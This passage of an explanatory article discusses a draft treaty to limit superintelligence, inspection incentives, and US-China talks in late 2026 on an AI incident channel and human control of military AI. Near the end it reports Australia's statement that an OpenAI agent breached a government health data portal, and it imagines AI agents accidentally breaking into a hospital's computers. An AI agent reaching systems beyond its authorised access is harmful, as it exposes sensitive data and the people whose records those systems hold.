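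Unlike the American surveillance court's judges, these inspectors have a strong motive to find violations, because their countries are rivals. A Chinese inspector in Texas wants to catch the Americans cheating and doesn't depend on Washington for pay or promotion. Inspectors can expose cheating but have no authority to stop it. Katzke and Futerman expect the prospect of a renewed race to deter most cheating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute behind the draft, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The draft would allow members to take protective action against any state that tried to build superintelligence, even one that had not joined.

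Under an agreement to limit AI, rival governments would have a motive to catch each other racing but little motive to protect each other's citizens. Chinese inspectors would have no reason to object if the American government used a permitted model to track protesters. Two powerful governments might also use the agreement to keep smaller countries, or their own critics, from having capable AI. Domestic courts and legislatures would still have to prevent these abuses. The US Senate would have a say at the start, because a treaty needs approval from two thirds of the senators voting.

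### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are far from any such treaty. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly the same, but Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side must share.

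On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

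Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

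Even Bessent's version doesn't define "major" or "involved". An officer who spends five seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by AI is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Neither government has announced a way to check that the other is complying.

Nothing announced so far limits training, permits inspections or relaxes export controls, which Washington tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

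The incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the channel covers only the United States and China. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, and it would have received no warning through this channel.

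Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Until Congress passes the FRONTIER Act or a similar law, the US government may sometimes first learn of an American company's accident from the Chinese government.
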